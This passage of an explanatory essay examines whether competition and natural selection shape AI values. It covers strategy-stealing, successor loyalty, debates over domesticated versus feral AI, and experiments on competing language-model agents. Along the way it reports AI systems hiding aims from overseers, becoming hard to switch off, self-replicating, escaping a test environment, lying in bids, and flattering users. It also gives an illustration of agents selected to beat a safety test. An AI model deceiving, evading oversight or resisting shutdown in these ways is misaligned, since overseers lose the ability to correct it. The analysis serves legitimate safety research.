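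The remaining remedy is to stop power-maximisers from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some of this, but it frightens him. He compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Good values might not be much of a handicap in competition. Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no built-in disadvantage. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips gets rich by building factories, an AI that serves people can build the same factories and spend the money on helping people. Christiano thinks people should aim for *flexible influence*, which they can use later for aims they have not yet worked out.

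He credits the basic argument to Jessica Taylor. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources, divided among 99 equal groups, and an AI with alien aims controls the other 1%. If every group acts as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each can expect as large a share of the future as the AI, so humans can expect 99% in total. The argument assumes that the total is fixed and that the human groups are no worse at pursuing influence than the AI. It also works better for majorities than for minorities, since a small group cannot copy a plan that depends on having many like-minded partners.

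A civilisation that values more than expansion might lose almost no ground in a race to settle space, even though such a race seems likely to favour pure expansion. In 2012 Shulman compared a civilisation that wanted to create rich, happy lives with one that wanted only to expand. Their probes would have to carry enormous stores of data anyway, so an added instruction to create good lives after the race might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the happier civilisation would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the random delays along the way.

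Carlsmith worries about a larger gap. Burning a whole galaxy might increase speed by 1%, and a civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy might refuse to burn it. Over ten billion light years, a 1% difference amounts to 100 million light years. Shulman answers that such a civilisation would burn galaxies too, as long as this increased what it could eventually use. And because the universe is expanding, only a limited region is within reach, so a small advantage cannot grow forever. One reader agreed, provided that the patient side held much of the frontier at the start and had the self-control to wait. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

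In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) argues that when two groups can see each other's launches, the one with more resources can take everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same places and using its surplus to make them faster. If the poorer group concentrates on a few very fast probes, the richer one can do the same. Copying therefore favours the richer group, whatever its values. This advantage disappears once both sides reach the highest speed a probe can survive, after which luck decides who arrives first.

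Sandberg also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a galaxy that somebody else has claimed, because the owner could destroy its resources instead of surrendering them. He makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources, since this threat might not deter a civilisation that simply wanted to see galaxies destroyed. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%, and guessed that unrestrained power-maximisers would therefore destroy about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about this.

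### Where copying fails

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail and considers a failure of alignment the most important. If every smart AI wanted paperclips, building a smart AI would be a good plan only for people who also wanted paperclips. Carlsmith is more concerned with failures that would remain once people could give AI whatever aims they chose.

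Moral constraints rule out some strategies. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal cannot copy a rival that does all three. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the holders of the other 99% have no way to copy the threat.

Some strategies rely on harmful means. If the most competitive way to run a society involved exploitation or tyranny, a society that copied it would give up the values it hoped to protect by winning. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith points out that this record covers only a small sample of possible political arrangements.

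Good values may also make an AI more vulnerable. An AI that wants to keep humans alive has to protect their bodies and food supply, while a rival without that concern could threaten to release a plague. Christiano notes that machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, so this difference could favour either side. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed, though he expects most would hate the idea.

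Persuasion may favour simple values. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue a subtler goal. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would want to live that way.

**Incaution** can save time, because an agent that never asks whether its strategy is wrong can act while others are still thinking. Sandberg shows that for a target a billion light years away, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the ship faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. But a civilisation gets this benefit only if it spends the year on engineering rather than moral philosophy.

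The last item is **indifference to value drift**. Agents who do not care what their successors want can avoid the effort of keeping them loyal.

Christiano adds that people spend most of what they have on the present. If humans held 99% of resources and devoted only a tenth of them to influencing the distant future, while an AI devoted all of its 1%, the AI would have about 9% of that influence. But he thinks the majority could respond by taxing savers, and could often stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying what it does. He therefore treats strategy-stealing as a good approximation.

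Carlsmith admits that his standard is severe, since he can pick the most dangerous rival from all possible values, including one that real competition might never produce. His list is therefore more useful as a set of dangers to check for than as evidence that good values lose. Still, he expects some pressure towards power-maximising, because an agent that comes to want money or growth for its own sake may have an advantage over one that wants them only as a means.

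### Keeping successors loyal

If agents could avoid all these disadvantages, values and competition would *decouple*, meaning that competition would no longer affect which values survive. An agent who loves leisure but has enough self-control can work as hard now as one who loves hard work, and take the leisure later. This is a reply to the simplest argument against decoupling, which is that the agent who loves hard work will earn more.

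*The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes Christiano's argument that selection will favour patience. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the distant future may have more children as a way to influence it. In the past, creatures mostly acted on short-term impulses, so those that wanted to help others did so at once, while those that wanted power accumulated it. An altruist who plans ahead would accumulate power first. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano distinguished two hopeful stories. In one, altruists use their influence to create a good world. In the other, people who want good lives for themselves bargain with one another until they have them. The argument about patience supports the first.

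Tomasik accepts that patient altruists might stay competitive, but he doubts they would gain an advantage. Wealthy people and the American military already plan strategically, and an egoist who expected to live for billions of years would care about the distant future as much as any altruist.

Patience also works only if the agent that finally uses the accumulated resources still wants what the first one wanted. Each major redesign of a digital mind could change its aims, so a careful agent has to check that its successors still share its own. An agent that only wants its successors to be powerful can skip this check.

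Suppose an agent's successors double their combined resources every generation, but in each generation 5% of those that still share the agent's aims lose them. Careful checking would prevent this but reduce growth from 100% to 80% a generation. After 20 generations, the unchecked successors would have about eight times the resources of the checked ones. Only 36% of those resources would still serve the agent's aims, but that is almost three times the checked successors' total. The agent would therefore do better by its own standards if it skipped the checks, although most of its successors would end up working for something else.

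Checks that slowed growth less would make loyalty worthwhile. If they reduced growth only to 95% of what it would be without checks, the careful line would have about 1.7 times as many resources serving the founder's aims as the careless line, but the careless line would still be larger overall. An agent who was happy with any powerful successor would still have an advantage over one who wanted loyal successors.

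This does not mean selection favours complete disloyalty, because a line whose members had nothing in common would not pass on its disloyalty either. People who expect values and competition to stay linked think selection may favour moderate loyalty, and less near a new frontier, where moving fast brings larger gains. They also point out that countries have gained lasting influence through colonies that later broke away.

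Defenders of decoupling reply that computers can correct copying errors, but as Bostrom noted of uploads, exact copying does not rule out deliberate changes. A designer could try to preserve the component that holds the aims and improve everything else, but today's AI systems do not separate aims from abilities so cleanly. Distance makes it even harder to keep values the same. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge observed that a probe sent to a galaxy billions of light years away could exchange only a few thoughts with home over billions of years. An AI that expected its probe's values to diverge might decide not to send it.

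The number of generations therefore matters greatly. At a loss of 5% a generation, 86% of the careless line's resources would still serve the founder's aims after three generations, but only 0.6% after a hundred. Sandberg notes that selection acts over many generations in Hanson's model, where colonists make short trips, but over few if probes fly straight to distant galaxies. He also assumes that the settlers' technology is already mature, which would leave them little reason to redesign their successors. The case for decoupling is much stronger with few generations and mature technology than during a period of rapid improvement in AI.

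### Who controls a world of power-maximisers?

If power-maximisers win, one could say that they are in control, because they want growth and they get it. If they had wanted to fill the galaxies with music instead, they could have used the same ships and factories to do it.

One could also say that nobody is in control. If any one power-maximiser had taken up music, it would have lost ground to the others, and the galaxies would have gone on burning. On this view the winners are like the ten firms that all liked speed and skipped their safety tests, because they got what they wanted but could not have got anything else.

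These answers apply to different worlds. If a single power-maximiser has defeated everyone else, it is in control, because it could change its mind without anyone punishing it. The same is true of a group that can make binding agreements and keep out newcomers. If many power-maximisers are still competing without such agreements, nobody is in control, even if they are all content. Both kinds of world could be evolutionary futures by Assadi's definition.

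*Three kinds of competitiveness*, from AI Impacts, describes a scenario that is harder to classify. Over several decades, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy, nobody holds most of the power, and the values of the bulk of the economy shape the future. Control over the future is mostly a competition in cost and performance, so whether this counts as diffuse control depends on which values a competitive AI can have. If a cheap and capable AI could have any values, the people who chose the values of the most successful systems would have a real say in the future. If only some values were compatible with being cheap and capable, competition would determine which values prevailed. The closer the strategy-stealing assumption is to the truth, the more the future depends on what the competitors want, so the assumption bears directly on whether anyone would be in control.

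A middle position is that competition goes on affecting values forever but may have many stable outcomes, so early choices could help decide which one the world reaches. Animals still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. The designers of the first advanced AI systems might likewise have a lasting influence on the world without controlling it.

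### How bad would it be?

Who controls a world and how good it is are separate questions. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that all-out competition would destroy everything of value or fill the world with suffering. But he also thinks people may be too pessimistic about power-maximisers. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent. Nobody knows whether every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, but if so, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Some people think beauty follows from good function, but Carlsmith gives missiles as an example of something functional that he does not find very beautiful.

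Millidge is more optimistic. His first example is plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one species has replaced all the others. One reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which other species gain by specialising against a type that has become common, reducing its advantage. Another is that an organism has limited energy, so spending more on one ability leaves less for the rest. He therefore expects competition to produce diversity rather than the countless copies of a single winner that the pessimists expect.

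He also thinks competition produced much of what people value in one another. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Affection helps hold such groups together, and anger leads people to punish cheats. AI systems might cooperate even better than humans, since they could also share thoughts directly.

Millidge says competition favours moral values only if agents have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, remember how others have treated them, and have limited computing power. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out every consequence of stealing. An AI that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it might cooperate nearly all the time without having anything we would recognise as moral values.

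Critics replied that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans, or any being that can enjoy it. Tomasik similarly expects cooperation among the powerful to last, but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will. Human history supports this doubt, since people evolved to cooperate with one another and still treat many other animals terribly. Millidge gives good reasons to expect cooperation between agents that can help or harm each other, but those reasons do not apply to beings that have nothing to offer and cannot fight back.

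A world under firm control could be worse than a competitive one. Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but he does not expect it to end suffering. Its rulers might simulate evolution on an astronomical scale, with animals that feel pain, or build minds that learn partly through suffering.

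## How strongly selection acts on firms and AI systems

The values that competition rewards spread only as fast as the agents without them fail, shrink or copy the winners. If this takes months rather than centuries, owners and governments have very little time to choose something else. Economists have measured the process in firms, but for AI systems there are mostly arguments, a few experiments and a short commercial record.

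### How long inefficient firms last

Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes nearly twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India. Gaps this large could hardly exist if competition quickly removed plants that fell behind.

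Plants that lag behind their industry tend to catch up over time. In the studies Syverson reviews, roughly 60% to 80% of a plant's productivity advantage or disadvantage carries over from one year to the next. If 70% carries over each year, a plant that starts 30% below its industry's average will typically be about 10% below it three years later.

Many firms fail. According to US government figures, about a fifth of new business establishments close within a year, half within five years and two-thirds within ten. Less efficient ones are more likely to close, but Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) found that differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in technical efficiency. They studied makers of simple goods such as concrete, for which they could separate the quantity a plant produced from the price it charged. Demand can vary between plants even for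 these goods, so a less efficient concrete maker with loyal local customers can outlast a more efficient one without them.

An experiment in India shows how inefficient a firm can be and still survive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave months of free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not known about the recommended practices or had doubted that they would be profitable. Better-managed rivals had not driven these firms out of business, partly because owners trusted only relatives to hold senior jobs, so the number of male relatives limited how far a well-run firm could grow.

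Industries change both through selection among firms and through firms changing themselves. Foster, Haltiwanger and Cornell Krizan (2001) estimated that the replacement of closing plants by new ones produced about a quarter of the productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, while improvements inside surviving plants produced about half. Fear of closing may have prompted many of those improvements, and the estimates don't separate them from the improvements managers would have chosen anyway.

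Still, the owners of productive plants have some choice about how to run them. A plant twice as productive as its weakest surviving rival could spend part of the difference on safety or shorter hours and remain in business. These studies don't show whether it could do so for two hundred years, because they cover only years or decades, and small gaps in growth can take centuries to matter. They also describe firms run by people, whereas an owner who could copy a trusted AI manager could open more factories without needing more sons to run them.

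### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. He expects companies and armies to adapt many different agents to their own needs. Developers will build new agents by modifying or imitating old ones, and even when they train one from scratch, they will reuse earlier designs and data. Agents that are cheaper or more accurate will spread faster. Selection acts over generations, however short they are, and Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within one human lifetime.

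He then argues that the traits that spread will tend to be selfish. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI never to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be to its advantage. Or suppose that an operator can easily switch off one AI, while another has become part of the company's daily operations. The operator will probably switch off the first, and the second will survive without having planned to.

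Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. This definition is broad enough to cover both an AI that hides its aims from its overseers and one that does a clerk's job so well that the clerk loses it. Evidence that useful software displaces workers is easy to find, but it supports only the claim that selection favours the second kind of AI. A market could strongly reward efficiency while penalising any system that deceived its owner.

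Hendrycks gives one historical example of competition eroding a safety property, in this case transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Modern neural networks learn for themselves and can do far more, but even their developers do not fully understand them. Developers made each step of this change deliberately, but a company that had insisted on inspectable rules would have had a much weaker product and probably could not have stayed among the leaders.

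Hendrycks sees little use in separating natural selection from *artificial selection*, in which people choose which variants to keep, because developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. He adds that anyone who thinks selection on AI will be negligible has to argue that AI will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents, or that competition among them will be weak.

### Wolves, dogs and airliners

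In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy the three conditions, but argue that the conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. Wolves and dogs both evolved by selection in this sense, but for thousands of years people have decided which dogs may breed. Many breeds are meek and obedient because owners killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using two definitions of selection. They say he shows that AI will undergo selection in the broad sense that includes dog breeding, then predicts the selfishness typical of selection in the wild.

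A population is *domesticated*, in this sense, if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition because companies decide which models to train, copy and release. House cats only partly meet it, since they mostly choose their own mates. Domestication doesn't make a population safe, because the result depends on what the breeders want. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

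AI development also differs from biological evolution in ways that weaken the comparison with wolves. Engineers can redesign a system in one large step instead of waiting for small mutations, and they can guess what a change will do before making it. Ideas pass between rival companies, so there are no separate lines of descent in which a trait could slowly build up.

Defenders of Hendrycks's argument could reply that a clever AI might hide its selfishness from its designers. Boudry and Friederich call this circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness in order to survive must already have selfish aims. They add that natural selection could cause such deception only if it grew over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

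An invented example suggests that breeders could eliminate an unwanted trait with a test that catches only half of the agents that have it. Suppose one AI agent in a thousand has a trait that makes it hard to switch off. In each round, operators remove half of the ordinary agents but only a tenth of those with the trait, and fill the gaps with copies of the survivors. Agents with the trait become a majority after 12 rounds. Now suppose that the operators also run a test each round that finds and removes half of the remaining agents with the trait. Only 45% of these agents then survive each round, against 50% of the others, so the trait dies out.

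But if one stubborn agent in a thousand also happens to pass the test every time, its copies will be a majority after about 24 rounds, and the test will have selected for agents that beat it. This happens only if such an agent exists and the operators don't improve their test before then, and the two sides disagree about whether those conditions hold.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that fierce competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer even as airlines competed for passengers. A careless airline loses customers and may also lose lawsuits. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, although some early critics expected competition to weaken its standards.

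These cases show that people can make a market reward safety, but not that a market will do so by itself. Airline passengers care about crashes, and investigators can usually establish which airline was at fault. In the safety-testing example, by contrast, the ten firms skip their tests because frightened customers avoid the whole industry, not just the careless firm. Nuclear regulators overrode the market, at a cost that some analysts consider too high.

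Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than airliners or reactors, because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and because its designers do not fully understand how it works. They point out that plant breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about genes, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Poor understanding makes accidents more likely, but it does not turn breeding into blind selection for selfishness.

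The reply is convincing against the claim that selection must produce selfish machines. It is less convincing as evidence that anybody controls the result, because people can carry out a selection that none of them can change. A dog breeder who dislikes barking can breed quiet dogs and lose only a few sales. If every breeder of quiet dogs went bankrupt, dogs would still be domesticated, but breeders' wishes would have little effect on what dogs were like.

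### How AI could go feral

Domesticated animals *go feral* when they escape and start choosing their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think the equivalent would be AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power or money. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. Even then, blind selection might not take over, because highly intelligent systems could plan their own evolution, as breeders plan the evolution of domesticated animals.

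In *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make much the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But they think AI is much closer to moving from the first to the second. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

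The comparison with dogs also has a weakness, according to the summary. Farmers bred animals for milk, wool or docility, none of which made the animals better at escaping. AI developers select for intelligence, which may make AI systems better at escaping. If the trait that sells also undermines control, each successful round of selection makes the next one harder to supervise.

Boudry answered in a commentary, and the three authors responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They say breeders will be able to judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by what they could see. He adds that a language model that deceives somebody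 has no stake in the result, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works.

That is true of a single conversation but less clear for a commercial model, because its owner may keep or drop it depending on how much users like it, and users may like a flattering lie. The stake Boudry has in mind builds up over many rounds of copying. Neither side has measured whether today's companies run enough such rounds, on the same trait and in the same direction.

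A reader of Boudry's essay objected that the line between domesticated and feral had already collapsed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in shows that agents can escape supervision for a while, but to evolve as feral organisms do, they would also have to make copies that differed from one another, pass those differences on, and survive for many generations while people tried to delete them. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that agents in a simulation with plentiful resources reproduced without being told to, but the simulation gave them the means.

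Although Boudry disagrees with Müller's group, he supports its call to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He takes the danger of feral replicators seriously, noting in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. A ban would have to define what it forbids. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable.

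### Models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the experiment most often cited as evidence that competition corrupts AI. El and Zou gave two small language models, Qwen and Llama, three jobs: selling products from Amazon listings, writing campaign statements for real candidates, and writing social media posts about news stories. The models wrote two versions of each text. Another AI then played twenty people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and picked a favourite.

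El and Zou trained each model on the message versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think. The trained models then competed against the originals on new items, and a stronger AI checked the messages for falsehoods. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

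| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

These figures are less dramatic than the headline numbers that Language Log reported. The 6.3% rise in sales is a win rate of 56.3% against the untrained model, not a rise in the number of products sold. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and it comes from a different training method than the sales figure. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, while Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

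The overall trend is still worrying. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In one example, the untrained model's sales pitch did not give a material for a watch case, while the pitch from the model trained with text feedback described the case as silicone, which the product listing did not mention. When real people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, so the gains were not limited to the simulated audience.

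It is less clear that the falsehoods caused the gains. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, this would explain only about a twentieth of the gain, assuming the checker caught most of them. A company could apparently have filtered out the falsehoods and kept nearly all the commercial benefit. By the same calculation, falsehoods could explain up to two-fifths of Qwen's gain on social media, so filtering them out might sacrifice more of the benefit there.

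The training in *Moloch's Bargain* was selection in a narrow sense, because the models produced varied messages and it kept those that won. But no model was forced out of the market, and no rivals copied the winner. El and Zou chose the goal and ran the training once. A company could choose another goal, such as approval from an audience that had checked the facts. The paper is therefore good evidence about what happens when a developer trains for popularity, but it provides no evidence about whether competition would let a developer train for something else.

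The same caution applies to *Evolving Deception* (Zonghao Ying, Haowen Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which six language models bid for contracts in 50 invented business settings. After a session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. But each agent revised its instructions only once, which is far too few times to show stability. The models also told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round bids even before any rewriting and without permission to deceive.

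### Twenty agents that can go bankrupt

Charlie Pilgrim, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, came much closer to testing selection itself. They created populations of twenty agents, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same hard arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

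One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that the agent wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one and gave it a reworded copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the rules, received no feedback and remembered nothing, so they could not plan. A third group had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

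| Group | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fined for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers or penalised accuracy. Models make fewer mistakes when they write out their working, but writing cost money. By the end, surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all twenty agents descended from a single founder. Selection on one trait had destroyed another, a small example of what Dafoe calls value erosion.

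Such experiments need a comparison group because accuracy can change without selection. In the third group, which had none, it rose by 29 points, perhaps by chance or because the rewording tended to produce more careful instructions. Selection may therefore account for only about half of the 57-point rise in the first market. In the second market, selection lowered accuracy despite any upward drift.

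The pressure was also extreme. An agent that wrote 309 tokens and earned 100 lost 209 a round, so it went bankrupt within five rounds. In the market that fined mistakes, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the average newcomer managed 37%. Selection is that harsh in very few real industries, as the long survival of inefficient factories shows. Customers in the second market also kept paying full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Real customers would leave if they could tell the answers were wrong, so the result applies best to work that buyers cannot or do not check. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one task, and they present the study as a demonstration that this can happen, not an estimate of how often it will.

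Selection can also spread selfishness through imitation rather than bankruptcy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Richard Willis, Jianing Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant. The assistants followed strategies that language models had written after being told to be either selfish or public-spirited. After each set of games, users compared results with a random peer and tended to adopt the model and attitude that had earned more.

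In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or gives it to a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. If everyone gives, everyone ends with two units instead of one. In a group of four, a giver gets back half of her unit, but in a group of 64 she gets back about a thirtieth. In larger groups, selfish assistants took over and everyone became poorer.

Willis's team wrote the selfish attitude into the instructions, so the study does not show that selfishness arises on its own. The players were also anonymous and could not negotiate, so they lacked most of the ways people escape such traps. The researchers say their method identifies where imitation tends to lead, but not how long a real population would take to get there.

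As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had a more mixed result. Agents played a repeated game of giving over ten generations, and the higher-scoring half survived each time and advised the newcomers. Generosity increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among those built on GPT-4o. This difference under the same survival rule counts against any simple law that selection favours selfish AI. It also suggests that developers have some influence, since what they put into a model affects how its behaviour changes under selection.

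### Selection among models on sale

Simulated markets can run for hundreds of generations, but their designers write the rules. Commercial AI has real customers and rivals, but only a few years of history. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for some time, is the best-documented case of users helping to decide which AI traits survive.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in trials liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. User approval had strengthened a trait that OpenAI said it did not want, and the company withdrew the update within days, with little apparent harm to its business.

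When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, some of whom described the old model as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The users' campaign brought GPT-4o back without the model having to plot its own survival. Hendrycks had predicted something similar in 2023: people would grow fond of charming AI systems, and proposals to destroy them would provoke outrage.

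In February 2026, about six months after restoring GPT-4o to ChatGPT, OpenAI retired it again and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. But the company also said that feedback from users who liked the model had shaped the personality of its successors. If so, some of what people liked about GPT-4o spread to a much larger audience even though the model itself was retired. Research on selection among AI systems should therefore track traits as well as models.

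Both sides can cite this history as evidence. OpenAI made every decision, as a breeder would, and overruled users twice. It also gave way to them once, then built some of their preferences into later products. The episode cannot show what OpenAI would have done if sticking to its decision had meant losing half its customers to a rival.

Competition has eliminated software even when its owner was rich and determined. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft once used its dominance to protect. Users left for faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft stopped developing it. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. In this case, competition favored speed and safety, which most users wanted.

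Developers may also respond to a rival before they lose anything to it, as Dafoe's fearful states do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce it. The clause makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on the conduct of the least careful company at the frontier, though it does not prove that competition has weakened anyone's safeguards.

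People remember the models that users fought for and forget those that companies quietly dropped, so a few famous cases don't show how strong selection usually is. A better test would track one trait, such as flattery, in every major company's models for a decade. If flattery kept returning after developers with different aims had removed it, and developers who kept it out lost customers, selection would be a strong influence on what models are like. If it stayed out of models whose developers didn't want it, developers would still be in control.
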